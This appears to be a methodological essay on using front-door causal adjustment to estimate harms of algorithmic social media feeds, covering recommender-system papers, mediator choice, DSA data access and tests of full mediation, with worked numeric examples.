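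The paper contains support for two likely explanations. One passage says that the discount applies only if the rider actually shares. The lower fare is then a result of the match, and controlling for it removes part of the effect of sharing. Another passage says that the fare is fixed once the rider authorises sharing, and that the app offers bigger discounts where a match is more likely. The chance of a match then influences both X and M, and the estimate is unbiased only if the fare and the cells together account for that chance. The data contain the fare each rider paid but not the alternative on the menu, so the controls do not include the discount itself. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that any bias is very small.

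They suggest to the companies that making sharing the default might raise drivers' tips on shared rides, which goes further than the estimate allows. A default would bring in many riders who have always declined to share, and the data don't show how they would tip with a stranger in the car. The average tip on shared rides might well rise because more generous people were taking them, but some of those people might tip less than they do now.

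### Where else an algorithm might set the mediator

Despite these doubts, the study defends each assumption for a particular case, using facts about how the mediator comes about. Imbens complained that people who use the tar example fail to do this. Bellemare and colleagues think the same pattern could work elsewhere in technology. A user chooses X, for instance by opening an app or starting a session. An algorithm then determines M, such as whether the user sees a new feature or a promotion, and the company later records an outcome such as spending. They add that an analyst would need the company's internal data and close knowledge of which inputs the algorithm uses.

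They also describe cases where the disturbance comes from error. In an example they credit to the economist Peter Hull, X is a criminal record, Y is employment and M is the result of a background check. Some checks miss real records and others report records that do not exist. If these mistakes are random, and a record affects hiring only through the check, an analyst can use them to separate the effect of the record from the effects of other differences between people with and without one. Because the mistakes occur in both directions, every combination of X and M appears in the data, so the analyst could estimate the average effect over everyone, not just the effect on the treated.

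A feed only partly fits the technology pattern. A user chooses the algorithmic feed, and software then selects the posts. But the ranker does this by predicting what each user will engage with, whereas ride-matching software uses the positions of cars and the timing of requests.

### Hidden Confounder Removal

In the best-known use of the criterion in a recommender, the mediator depends on a decision by the user. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Hidden Confounder Removal, a method meant to improve recommendations, not to measure harm. The treatment is an item's features, and the outcome is a "like", the paper's term for what a user does after clicking: finishing a video or giving it a thumbs-up on Tiktok and Kwai, or buying a product on Taobao.

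The hidden confounder here is a property of the item, such as product quality. A shopping platform that hosts other companies' products cannot inspect them all, so quality is missing from its data. Good products tend to cost more and to please buyers more, so a model that learns only correlations may learn that buyers like high prices and recommend too many expensive items. News events similarly confound the data on video platforms. The COVID-19 pandemic led to more face masks in videos and more interest in videos about the epidemic, so a model could wrongly learn that viewers like masks.

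Merkov and colleagues consider adjusting for all of the ranker's inputs, but a platform that did this could still miss such a confounder. Their treatment is the recommendation itself, which the platform's software makes. For Zhu and colleagues, the treatment is the item's content, which sellers and video makers choose for reasons the platform may never learn.

Zhu and colleagues use two mediators together: whether the user clicks, and a numerical summary of how well the item's features match the user's. For each user, they apply the front-door formula with items in the place of feeds. Taken literally, the formula would require them to average over every item in the catalogue each time they scored one. They avoid this by assuming that the probability of a like splits into two factors, one for the mediators and one for the item:

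P(y | x, m) = h₁(m) × h₂(x)

Averaging the second factor over all items gives one number per user. This number is the same for every item being scored, so it cannot affect their order, and the final score omits it. That score is the predicted probability of a click multiplied by h₁. A study of harm would need the omitted constant, because without it the score shows which item has the larger effect but not how large the effect is.

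The factorisation also makes a failure of overlap harder to see. The model computes the match summary from the user and the item, so the summary is fixed once both are known. The formula requires knowing how a user would respond to one item's features combined with another item's match summary, and no such combination can appear in a log. The missing values come from the assumed form of the equation, and another equation that fitted the log equally well could give different ones.

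### Are clicks a valid mediator?

In *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a review of more than 120 papers, Luo, Zhuang and colleagues objected that clicks are confounded too. If the hidden cause of likes also affects clicks, the second and third front-door conditions fail. The pandemic example supports their objection, because public anxiety about a virus would surely affect which videos people open as well as which they finish. Yet Zhu and colleagues' diagram has no arrow from the hidden confounder to the click.

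Luo and colleagues conclude that front-door adjustment "finds little application in recommender systems because of the lack of eligible variables". Hidden Confounder Removal is the only front-door method in their table of models for confounded data. They also complain that researchers working on causal recommendation often leave their assumptions unstated or even violate them.

Zhu and colleagues discuss the threat that an item's features might lead to likes by a route their mediators miss. They argue that clicks and the match summary should be sufficient for routes that depend on the user. They admit that the method cannot handle routes that affect all users alike, but think these can be ignored because recommenders are meant to personalise.

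This defence is weak even for ranking. A short video is easier to finish than a long one, whoever is watching, and finishing counts as a like. An effect that is the same for every user can still differ between items and so change their order. The defence also covers only full mediation, not the objection that clicks are confounded.

In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues also leave out any hidden common cause of the user's features and likes, reasoning that it is unlikely to change how items rank for a given user. That is fair for their purpose, because if a cheerful person likes everything more, the order of that person's recommendations stays the same. But hidden causes on the user's side are the main problem for a study of feed harm. Even if Hidden Confounder Removal worked perfectly, that would not show that the front-door criterion can remove this sort of confounding.

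### Why better rankings do not validate an effect

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on public data from the three platforms, each with roughly 36,000 to 49,000 users. They trained models on the earliest 70% of clicks and tried to predict later likes. One of their measures, Recall@100, is the share of the items a user later liked that appear among the model's top 100 recommendations:

| Platform | Hidden Confounder Removal | Best competing method | Relative gain |
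|---|---|---|---|
| Tiktok | 0.0355 | 0.0318 | 12% |
| Kwai | 0.0291 | 0.0282 | 3% |
| Taobao | 0.0516 | 0.0444 | 16% |

The method also came first on nearly all the other measures. But on Tiktok, when the list was cut to 50 items, a competitor that estimates a substitute for the hidden confounder scored slightly higher (0.0245 against 0.0244).

These results show that the method recommends well on these data, but not that it estimates causal effects correctly. The later likes come from the same sort of log as the training data, which hidden causes still affect. To predict such a log, a model should learn P(y | x), not P(y | do(x)).

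In the running example, judging the estimates by predictive accuracy would favor the naive one, even though the front-door estimate correctly answers the causal question. Suppose an analyst uses each estimate to predict distress among new users who choose their own feeds. The naive rates of 0.40 and 0.18 would be exactly right, while the front-door rates of 0.31 and 0.27 would be off by nine percentage points on each feed.

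Zhu and colleagues have a partial answer. Hidden causes such as news events change over time, so a model that has removed their temporary effects should do better on later data than one that has learned them. Their method did lose less accuracy over time than a simple model trained only on likes. However, many things can help a model generalise, and their own tests suggest the causal step was not always the most important one.

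In one of these tests, they switched off the front-door adjustment when making recommendations and left the rest of the system unchanged. Recall@100 on Taobao fell only from 0.0516 to 0.0501, so the unadjusted version kept about four-fifths of the lead over the best competitor. On Tiktok it fell from 0.0355 to 0.0352. In another test, they stopped the click model and the like model from sharing learned information about users and items. Sharing is an ordinary engineering technique with no causal meaning, but removing it lowered Recall@100 more on both platforms, to 0.0442 on Taobao and 0.0325 on Tiktok. On Kwai, removing the adjustment had the slightly larger effect, lowering the score from 0.0291 to 0.0224, compared with 0.0235 when sharing was removed.

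A convincing test of the causal claim would need data from an experiment that randomized the items' features, or at least the recommendations. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) came a little closer by choosing test data so that popular items did not dominate, which imitates an experiment that shows every item equally often. This corrects for popularity but not for hidden reasons why particular users chose particular items.

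### Models that construct their own mediator

Luo and colleagues complain of a lack of eligible variables, but several other front-door recommenders construct a mediator instead of searching for one. These models aim to predict ratings, purchases, clicks or uploads, and none of them estimates harm.

In Xu and colleagues' model, the treatment X is the item that a user interacts with, and the mediator M is the item's fixed features, such as a laptop's colour, brand and memory. M seems protected from confounding because neither the user's mood nor the weather can change a laptop's memory. But the item completely determines its features, so M does not vary among people with the same X. Xu and colleagues create variation by adding random noise to each item's description, on the grounds that individual products differ slightly because of quality control. Nobody observed how users responded to those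 differences, so the noise provides no evidence about the effect of M on Y.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that item features may not carry the whole effect, though they expect any direct effect to be small if the features are well chosen. They also acknowledge that the quantity they want is not identifiable, because no user ever encounters one item with another item's features. Their model instead uses information from similar items, as recommenders usually do. This is a sensible way to make recommendations, but it gives up the guarantee that makes the front-door formula attractive.

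In other models, the mediator is inside the software. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems*, study how a user's past behaviour affects the next action. Recommenders commonly compress a user's history into a list of numbers and predict from it. Zhang and colleagues use this list as the mediator and argue that it satisfies full mediation because it contains all the information about the past that the model uses.

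This is true of the model's predictions but not of the person. Someone who watched ten angry videos yesterday may return today because of a habit or a lingering mood, and neither has to pass through the recommender's internal numbers. Those numbers affect the person only by influencing what the recommender shows next. Lack of variation is again a problem, because an ordinary model produces one list for each history. Zhang and colleagues run several different models on the same history and treat their outputs as different values of the mediator. This variation comes from differences between pieces of software, so it cannot show how a user would respond to any change.

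Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Endogenous Logic*, reason in much the same way about online shopping. Their model turns a chain of actions, such as viewing a product and putting it in the cart, into a mediator and then predicts purchases from the mediator alone. They say that this design "structurally fulfills" the front-door requirements. A designer can prevent the program from using any other route from browsing to buying, but real shoppers' browsing can still affect their purchases by other routes. *Causal Inspired Multi Modal Recommendation* (2025) likewise relies on learned stand-ins, which are variables meant to represent the user's preferences after the model has masked connections it classifies as spurious.

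The largest application is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *ALM-MTA*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which watched videos led a person to upload one. The treatment is the sequence of videos watched, the outcome is an upload, and the mediator is the unobserved process by which watching leads to creating. They represent this process with a proxy, derived by comparing the upload with the videos the person had watched. The proxy therefore depends partly on the outcome, even though a mediator must come before it.

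Liu and colleagues recognise that such a proxy could reveal the outcome, so they train their model to make it hard for a second model to predict uploads from the mediator. This may prevent the problem, but it may also remove some of the effect they want to measure, because a mediator that carries the whole effect of watching on uploading ought to help predict uploads.

They tested the system in a live service with 400 million daily users, and report that it increased the number of daily active creators by 0.6% and the number of daily users by 0.04%. This is better evidence than a ranking score from an old log, because real people responded to a changed service. But it doesn't show that the model correctly identified which videos caused people to upload. Showing people more videos of a kind that tends to precede uploads could increase uploads even if the model often credited the wrong video.

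## Choosing the treatment, the mediator and the harm measure in a feed

A study of harm needs a mediator that actually happened to the user between the choice of a feed and any distress that follows, rather than one a model constructed to improve its predictions. The analyst also has to define the treatment and choose a measure of harm. Defining the treatment comes first, because the mediator has to happen after it.

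### The treatment

An estimate is most useful when it measures the effect of something that somebody could do. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that the overall effect of social media gives regulators little to act on, because nobody can realistically remove social media from a whole population. They recommend studying particular design choices instead.

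If the treatment X is the algorithmic feed, a platform can intervene on it by changing a setting, and legislators can order the change. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that does not use profiling (Peers, 2026). California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s, according to Stanciuc (2026). A ban amounts to do(X = 0) for everyone it covers. The option the DSA requires changes the feed only for people who take it up, and the effect on them may differ from the average effect.

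The setting also has to last. If an app keeps switching people back to the algorithmic feed, X = 0 describes only the feed they started with, and the two groups end up with much the same treatment. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes a case that the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta because Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram struggled to find the non-profiled feed and save it permanently. An Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in October 2025, and EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that most Dutch users have been able to choose between a profiled and a chronological feed since early 2026.

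A log also shows what happens when one person changes feeds while most of their friends do not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone on a chronological feed still receives posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. A ban would change the friends' feeds too, so its effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

If the treatment is opening a session, it represents letting someone into the app at a particular time. Platforms can prevent some sessions. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. However, someone who never opens the app sees no posts, so, as with shared rides, the effect can be identified from the log only for people who did open it. An hour in the app at midnight may also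 mean an hour less sleep, whatever the feed contained, and that harm does not pass through any mediator made of posts.

If the treatment is following a recommendation, intervening on it means making someone watch a particular video, which neither a regulator nor a platform can do. Autoplay comes closest, because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. A platform can decide whether to show the recommendation, but that is a different treatment, which the ranker controls. The ranker fills its slots before anyone follows a recommendation, so those slots cannot mediate the effect of following it. Later slots could, since watching a video changes what the platform recommends next, but the video may also distress the viewer directly, and that effect would bypass the later slots.

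The choice of feed is therefore the best of these treatments. Platforms and regulators can change it, and everything the feed then shows comes after it.

### Candidate mediators

Several events lie between the choice of feed and distress:

choice of feed → intended top slots → posts on the screen → clicks and watch time → beliefs or mood → distress

The intended top slots are the first places in the list the software prepares when the user opens the app, before any scrolling. The ranker fills these slots on the algorithmic feed, while the newest posts from followed accounts fill them on the chronological feed. A study could record the share of the first 20 slots that contain hostile posts.

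In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak use a similar measure for YouTube, the fraction of videos in a recommended list that are harmful. They ran automated accounts through 30 rounds of recommendation and watching, and recorded YouTube's original list separately from the video each account then watched. A front-door study of people must also record what the feed recommends separately from what each person watches.

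The table rates each candidate against the three front-door conditions:

| Candidate mediator | Full mediation | No confounding with choice of feed | No confounding with distress, within a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended top slots | Weak: posts further down and longer sessions bypass them | Fair, if W includes what the ranker knew about the user | Fair, if W also accounts for the news that day |
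| Posts on the screen | Fair: they include posts further down, but not lost sleep | Weak: taste affects how far people scroll | Weak: mood and free time affect scrolling too |
| Clicks and watch time | Weak: a post can upset someone who scrolls past it | Poor: taste directly affects what people open | Poor: mood directly affects it too |
| Beliefs or mood | Good: most routes to distress pass through them | Poor: taste and mood are closely related | Poor: illness, work and family affect both mood and distress |

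Later steps usually carry more of the effect, but clicks are an exception, because someone can read an insulting headline and feel worse without opening it. Mood, by contrast, is so close to distress that estimating the second link, from mood to distress, may amount to little more than comparing two measurements of the same thing.

### Why impressions are partly the user's doing

Suppose two people on the algorithmic feed receive the same list of 100 posts, with 30 hostile posts spread evenly through it. One reads the first 20 posts, 6 of them hostile, and the other reads all 100. If heavy exposure means seeing at least ten hostile posts, only the second person is heavily exposed, although both received the same list. That person may have kept scrolling because they enjoy arguments, or because they were lying awake unhappy. Either way, heavy exposure (the mediator) shares a cause with distress.

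The intended slots avoid this problem because both people had 6 hostile posts in the first 20. Using the share of hostile posts on the screen instead of their number would remove the difference in this example but might not in a real feed, because apps often fetch more posts as people scroll, and the ranker may choose them based on what the person has just lingered on.

This makes some logs more useful than they appear. A front-door study needs something close to a list of what the system made available, like the news-platform records in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, even though such a list is a weak measure of attention. The Toutiao log suggests that platforms can store such records.

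The intended slots still depend on users' tastes. The ranker has learned from past clicks, so people who enjoy conflict may get more hostile posts before they touch the screen. The analyst has to include the ranker's inputs in W, so that people are compared only with others who have the same feed and the same inputs. Even then, the slots depend on when each person chooses to open the app, so W should also include people's usual hours of use from before they chose a feed.

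The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* summarises interviews with 27 UK adolescents who shared their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Repeated exposure often mattered more to them than any single post, which suggests measuring slots over weeks. But they reported that the platforms treated disagreeing with a comment as a sign of interest. Longer studies are therefore harder, because the slots in week three may reflect how the user reacted in week one.

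The analyst cannot simply add the ranker's later inputs to W, because the choice of feed affects those inputs. The analyst needs inputs recorded daily and a version of the formula for repeated measurements, such as the longitudinal one that Breum and colleagues study.

### Early or late?

Early mediators are less exposed to preferences, but the effect can more easily bypass them. An extension of the running example shows both errors. Let S = 1 mean that the top slots contain many hostile posts, which has probability 0.6 on the algorithmic feed and 0.2 on the chronological one. The probability of heavy hostile exposure on the screen is now

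P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5S + 0.2U + 0.1X

People who enjoy conflict scroll further, which adds the 0.2U. The algorithmic feed keeps everyone scrolling longer, which adds the 0.1X. The probability of distress is still 0.10 + 0.10M + 0.30U.

The feed raises the chance of heavy exposure by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its true effect on distress is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. An analyst without data on taste could get three other answers:

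| Method | Estimated effect on distress |
|---|---|
| Naive comparison of feeds | 0.222 |
| Front-door with posts on the screen | 0.062 |
| Front-door with intended top slots | 0.020 |
| True effect | 0.030 |

The estimate from the top slots is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which leaves out the third of the effect that comes from longer scrolling. The estimate from posts on the screen includes that third, but it is twice the true effect because it also counts some of the distress that goes with a taste for conflict as an effect of hostile posts.

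With other numbers, the later mediator could be the better choice. Posts on the screen would give exactly the right answer if taste had no effect on scrolling. But the error from using the slots is more acceptable, because the estimate still has a clear interpretation and the estimate from posts on the screen does not. Provided that the slots are unconfounded, the slot estimate describes the harm that the feed does through its top slots, which a platform could reduce by reordering posts. If every other route is also harmful, it is a lower bound on the total harm.

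A feed might also distress people with frightening news or pictures of enviable lives, so an analyst can capture more of the effect by recording more about each slot. But the data soon become too sparse. Ten yes-or-no labels give 1,024 possible combinations, and estimating the average effect requires every combination that occurs to appear on both feeds. It is better to choose a few kinds of content before looking at the outcomes.

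Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, show one way to define such labels. They attach a warning to a film only if at least 75% of voters agreed that it applied. They also calculate an amplification score by dividing the share of a user's top recommendations that carry a warning by the share in the user's history. That score is useful for auditing a recommender, but it would make a bad mediator because its denominator reflects the user's taste.

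### Measuring harm

The Kessler K6 is a common measure of distress. It has six questions about how often someone has felt, for instance, nervous, hopeless or worthless in the past 30 days. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and researchers often treat a total of 13 or more as serious distress. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Researchers have validated both scales against clinical interviews, which is a good reason to prefer them to a question invented for one study. The front-door formula works equally well for average scores, so researchers don't need to sort people into distressed and not distressed.

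Researchers often measure hostility to political opponents with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In American studies, they commonly subtract a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. That gap also grows when people become fonder of their own party, so the rating of the other party alone measures hostility more directly. In a country with many parties, researchers have to decide in advance which parties' ratings to count. They could, for instance, average the ratings of all the parties a person does not support, weighted by vote share.

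Effects on these outcomes may be small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that randomised experiments have found fairly stable effects on what people see but weak or conflicting effects on attitudes. In studies with Meta, changes to the feed altered people's exposure to uncivil posts and to posts from their own political side but had virtually no effect on their political attitudes. A front-door study therefore needs enough people to estimate the link from exposure to harm. In the extended example, the study would need roughly 3,200 completed surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.02 effect through the top slots, even before any adjustment for W.

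#### Engagement is a different outcome

If an analyst has a log but no survey and uses engagement as the outcome, the front-door formula estimates the feed's effect on engagement, which can rise or fall when someone is harmed. An upset person might argue in the replies for an hour or close the app. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) treats clicks and harm as separate quantities that a recommender has to trade off.

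Engagement is not evidence of harm, even when the content carries a warning. Kovacs and colleagues sampled 1,000 users of a fan-fiction site and found that 73% interacted more with works labelled as pornography than with works without the label, but many of these readers presumably wanted to read pornography.

#### Timing

The outcome should describe a period after people choose a feed. The K6 scale measures distress over the past 30 days, so a survey one week after the choice would mostly measure the three weeks before it. A study that uses this scale should therefore last longer than 30 days. Researchers should also survey people before they choose, because earlier distress may affect both the choice and their final answers.

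It is usually better to record the mediator, the slots, until the day of the final survey than to stop two weeks earlier, provided that the log also contains the ranker's inputs for each day. Stopping early breaks full mediation, because the feed can affect distress through posts in those two weeks. The drawback of recording until the survey is that someone's distress in the last month may change how they react to posts and so change their later slots.

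Past use also matters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, who stop for a week. They would lose little fluency, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, data on people who leave an algorithmic feed after ten years show the effect of leaving, which need not be the reverse of the effect of joining.

#### Linking surveys to logs, and people who don't answer

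A platform can invite a random sample of users to a survey and store their answers under the same code as their logs. Outside researchers can recruit people, but they need each person's consent to match the answers to an account. European law gives special protection to data about health and political opinions, so either harm measure requires extra care.

The first front-door link, from feed to slots, needs no survey data, so the analyst can calculate it from everyone in the log. Only the estimate of the second link, from slots to harm, depends on who answers the survey. If the chance of answering depends only on the feed, the slots and W, comparisons among similar people remain valid, and weighting can make the respondents resemble the whole population.

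Weighting on these facts cannot correct the bias that arises when the response rate depends on distress itself. In the original running example, suppose that 30% of distressed users answer and 60% of everyone else does. On the algorithmic feed, the measured distress rate falls from 0.44 to 0.28 among users with heavy exposure and from 0.34 to 0.20 among the rest. On the chronological feed, it falls from 0.26 to 0.15 with heavy exposure and from 0.16 to 0.09 without it. The estimate of the second link then falls from 0.10 to about 0.07, and the estimated effect falls from 0.04 to 0.028, even though the first link is estimated without error.

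A survey before the choice helps with people who drop out later, because the analyst can give more weight to respondents whose initial distress was similar. Researchers can also offer a random sample of non-respondents more money to answer, then check whether they are more distressed than those who answered without the extra money.

### Who can obtain the logs

A platform's own analysts can get data on the choice of feed, the slots and the ranker's inputs if the company stores them, but outsiders have far less. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts. In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

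Article 40 of the DSA offers two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts, but these are little help here because they don't show what the software prepared for a particular person. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open to "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also study a systemic risk. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being and negative effects on civic discourse as systemic risks, so distress and political hostility should both qualify.

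The data that researchers may request under Article 40(4) suit a front-door study well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists as examples each user's exposure to content and history of engagement, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. It also expects researchers to combine these data with other sources, presumably including surveys. However, a platform can object that it does not have the data, and many platforms may never have stored the slots that users did not reach.

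The route had produced no data by September 2026. Applications opened in October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference talk on 16 September that regulators had not approved any. The speaker, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, also described the platforms' catalogues of available data as superficial, which makes it hard for applicants to know what to request.

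Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe an early request for TikTok data that was refused after failing on five of seven counts, including the team's justification of the data and time periods it wanted. The team could not prove that its members were researchers, because its documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

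Data on the chronological feed may be especially sparse. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) to stop collecting and processing data to profile users while the non-profiled feed is on. This need not stop a platform from recording which posts it delivered, but an applicant should check that comparable records exist for both feeds.

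Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles with a browser add-on that saves the list of posts before a consenting user scrolls. The add-on would miss activity in phone apps and the ranker's inputs. Without those inputs, researchers have a much weaker case for treating the slots as unconfounded.

### A study to copy

A study could start when a platform first offers its users a lasting choice between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and recruit enough adults for at least 5,000 to complete the final survey. Before choosing, participants would take the K6 and rate each major party from 0 to 100. The researchers would also save W: the accounts participants follow, their past clicks, their usual hours of use and the ranker's other inputs. X is the feed each person picks, and the researchers would record any later switches, because a switch lets taste change the slots. For the next six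 weeks, they would save the first 20 slots when each person first opens the app each day, together with the ranker's inputs at that moment. They would label hostile posts from any account with a classifier that human raters have checked. M is 1 if the average share of hostile posts exceeds a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, and the researchers would check that people with similar W fall on both sides of it on both feeds. After six weeks, participants would repeat the K6 and the party ratings, which measure Y, and the researchers would offer a random sample of non-respondents more money to answer. They would calculate the link from X to M from everyone who made the choice, and the link from M to Y from those who answered. They would report the result as the harm the feed does through its top slots, unless there is separate evidence that the other routes are negligible.

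## Checking that the mediator carries the whole effect

The front-door formula can return the same number whether or not the feed also causes harm by routes that bypass the mediator, so evidence for full mediation has to come from outside the calculation. An analyst has to list the possible routes and find out whether each one matters.

### Routes that bypass the mediator

A good first step is to list everything the feed setting changes in the app, then trace how each change could lead to distress. Any chain that reaches distress without passing through the mediator is a bypass. Chains that begin after the mediator are not bypasses. For example, if hostile posts draw someone into an argument and the replies keep them awake, the lost sleep is part of the effect of hostile posts.

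With exposure to hostile posts as the mediator, at least five routes need attention:

| Route | How it could bypass hostile posts | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions and lost sleep | The algorithmic feed is harder to put down, whatever it contains | Night-time use is the same when the platform assigns feeds at random |
| Notifications | The app sends more alerts to people on the algorithmic feed | The alert system ignores the feed setting, and randomly assigned groups get equally many alerts |
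| Advertising | The algorithmic feed carries more advertisements, or more upsetting ones | Both feeds carry the same number and kinds of advertisements |
| Social comparison | The algorithmic feed contains more pictures of enviable lives | Such pictures fill the same share of slots on both feeds |
| Friends' changed behaviour | The algorithmic feed shows fewer posts from friends, who then get fewer replies and drift away | Contact between friends is the same in a trial that assigns whole groups of friends to one feed |

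Each route around the mediator has two links, and it carries no effect if either is missing. Advertising, for example, carries no effect if the feed does not change the advertisements, or if the change does not distress anyone.

Comparing night-time use between people who chose different feeds would not settle the first link, because people who sleep badly may prefer the algorithmic feed. Randomised tests are much better evidence, even if nobody surveyed users about harm. A test that recorded only session times, alerts and advertisements could rule out three of the five routes.

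A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter, so the analyst should work out the most harm that a route bypassing the mediator could cause. Suppose a test shows that the algorithmic feed adds no more than three minutes of night-time use, and sleep research suggests that losing three minutes of sleep raises the chance of distress by no more than 0.002. That route could then hardly affect an estimate of 0.04.

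### What a missed route does to the estimate

Suppose the algorithmic feed in the running example also makes people sleep less, which adds 0.05 to their chance of distress whatever they see. The probability of distress becomes 0.10 + 0.10M + 0.30U + 0.05X, and the true total effect rises from 0.04 to 0.09.

| | Distress, algorithmic feed | Distress, chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
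| True effect of assigning everyone to a feed | 0.360 | 0.270 | 0.090 |
| Front-door estimate | 0.335 | 0.295 | 0.040 |
| Naive comparison | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.270 |

The front-door estimate is still 0.04. In its second step, the formula averages distress over the feeds that people actually chose. Half of the people chose the algorithmic feed, so half of the sleep effect (0.025) enters both front-door rates and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

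An analyst cannot detect the sleep effect from the log. The distress rates in all four combinations of feed and exposure would be exactly the same if there were no sleep effect, a taste for conflict raised distress by 0.383 instead of 0.30, and the baseline were slightly lower, at 0.083. The feed's true effect would then be 0.04 instead of 0.09.

The front-door estimate is too low here because both routes are harmful. If the second route instead helped lonely people find company, and this lowered the chance of distress by 0.06, the total effect would be 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The feed would then reduce distress on average, but the front-door estimate would still be a harm of 0.04. An analyst can therefore call the estimate a lower bound on the harm only after arguing that the missed routes are harmful on balance.

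### Can a statistical test settle it?

A common test for a direct effect of the feed compares the distress of people who have the same exposure but different feeds. A difference in distress doesn't establish a direct effect, because taste alone can produce it. In the original running example, taste alone produced the coefficient of 0.18 on X.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) proves that, barring exact cancellations, the difference this test measures is zero only if the mediator carries the whole effect, nothing unrecorded affects both mediator and outcome, and nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome other than through the mediator. People use the front-door criterion because they think the last condition is false, so they should expect the test to fail even when mediation is full. If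 the test did pass, back-door adjustment would give the same answer and the front-door calculation would be unnecessary.

Exact cancellation is unlikely but can mislead badly. If the feed directly lowered distress by 0.18, this would cancel the 0.18 due to taste. The test would pass and the front-door estimate would be 0.04, although the feed's total effect would be to lower distress by 0.14.

Randomising the feed removes confounding by users' tastes. In a randomised version of the sleep example, the same comparison would give distress rates of 0.40 and 0.35 among heavily exposed users, and the difference would equal the direct effect of 0.05. But a difference could also arise because exposure and distress share an unrecorded cause, and this test cannot distinguish that from a direct effect.

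Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, offer a test that allows for such causes. They illustrate it with an experiment in Saudi Arabia in which researchers told some men that other men were more open to women working outside the home than they had thought. The men could then sign their wives up for a job-search service, and the wives of informed men later applied for more jobs. If sign-ups explained the whole increase, and the information never discouraged anyone from signing up, then women who applied for jobs without being signed up should have been no more common in the informed group. They were more common, so the information must also have worked in some other way. Among women whose husbands would not have signed them up with or without the information, Kwon and Roth estimate that it led at least 11% to apply for jobs.

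This test can prove that a bypass exists, but it can easily miss one. In the randomised sleep example, the test compares the share of users on each feed who are distressed without heavy exposure. That share is 0.4 × 0.30 = 12% on the algorithmic feed and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% on the chronological feed. Only a larger share on the algorithmic feed would reveal a bypass, so the test misses this one. The algorithmic feed moves so many people out of the group without heavy exposure that the direct effect would have to exceed 0.25, five times its actual size, before the test could detect it.

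An experiment that measured distress would already give the feed's total effect, so these tests are most useful for reusing the same mediator on logs from another year or country. Huber and colleagues applied their stricter test to the Saudi experiment and to a trial of therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan, and it rejected the mediators in both.

### Several mediators

If a route matters, the analyst can add it to the model as another mediator. Which mediators the model needs depends on how they are connected:

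- Parallel: X → M₁ → Y and X → M₂ → Y. The model needs both.
- In series: X → M₁ → M₂ → Y. Either is enough.
- Mixed: X → M₁ → M₂ → Y and X → M₂. The model needs M₂, and M₁ is optional.

In an appendix to their ride-sharing paper, Bellemare and colleagues simulated all three cases with 100,000 observations each. A hidden confounder affected treatment and outcome but not the mediators.

| Diagram | True effect | Both mediators | M₁ only | M₂ only |
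|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.246 | Not reported |
| In series | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| Mixed | 0.375 | 0.370 | 0.124 | 0.370 |

In the parallel case each mediator carries half the effect, so leaving one out loses half. In the mixed case M₁ alone captures only the third of the effect that starts with it. (The appendix says at one point that omitting M₁ breaks the first front-door condition, but its own results show that the problem is omitting M₂.)

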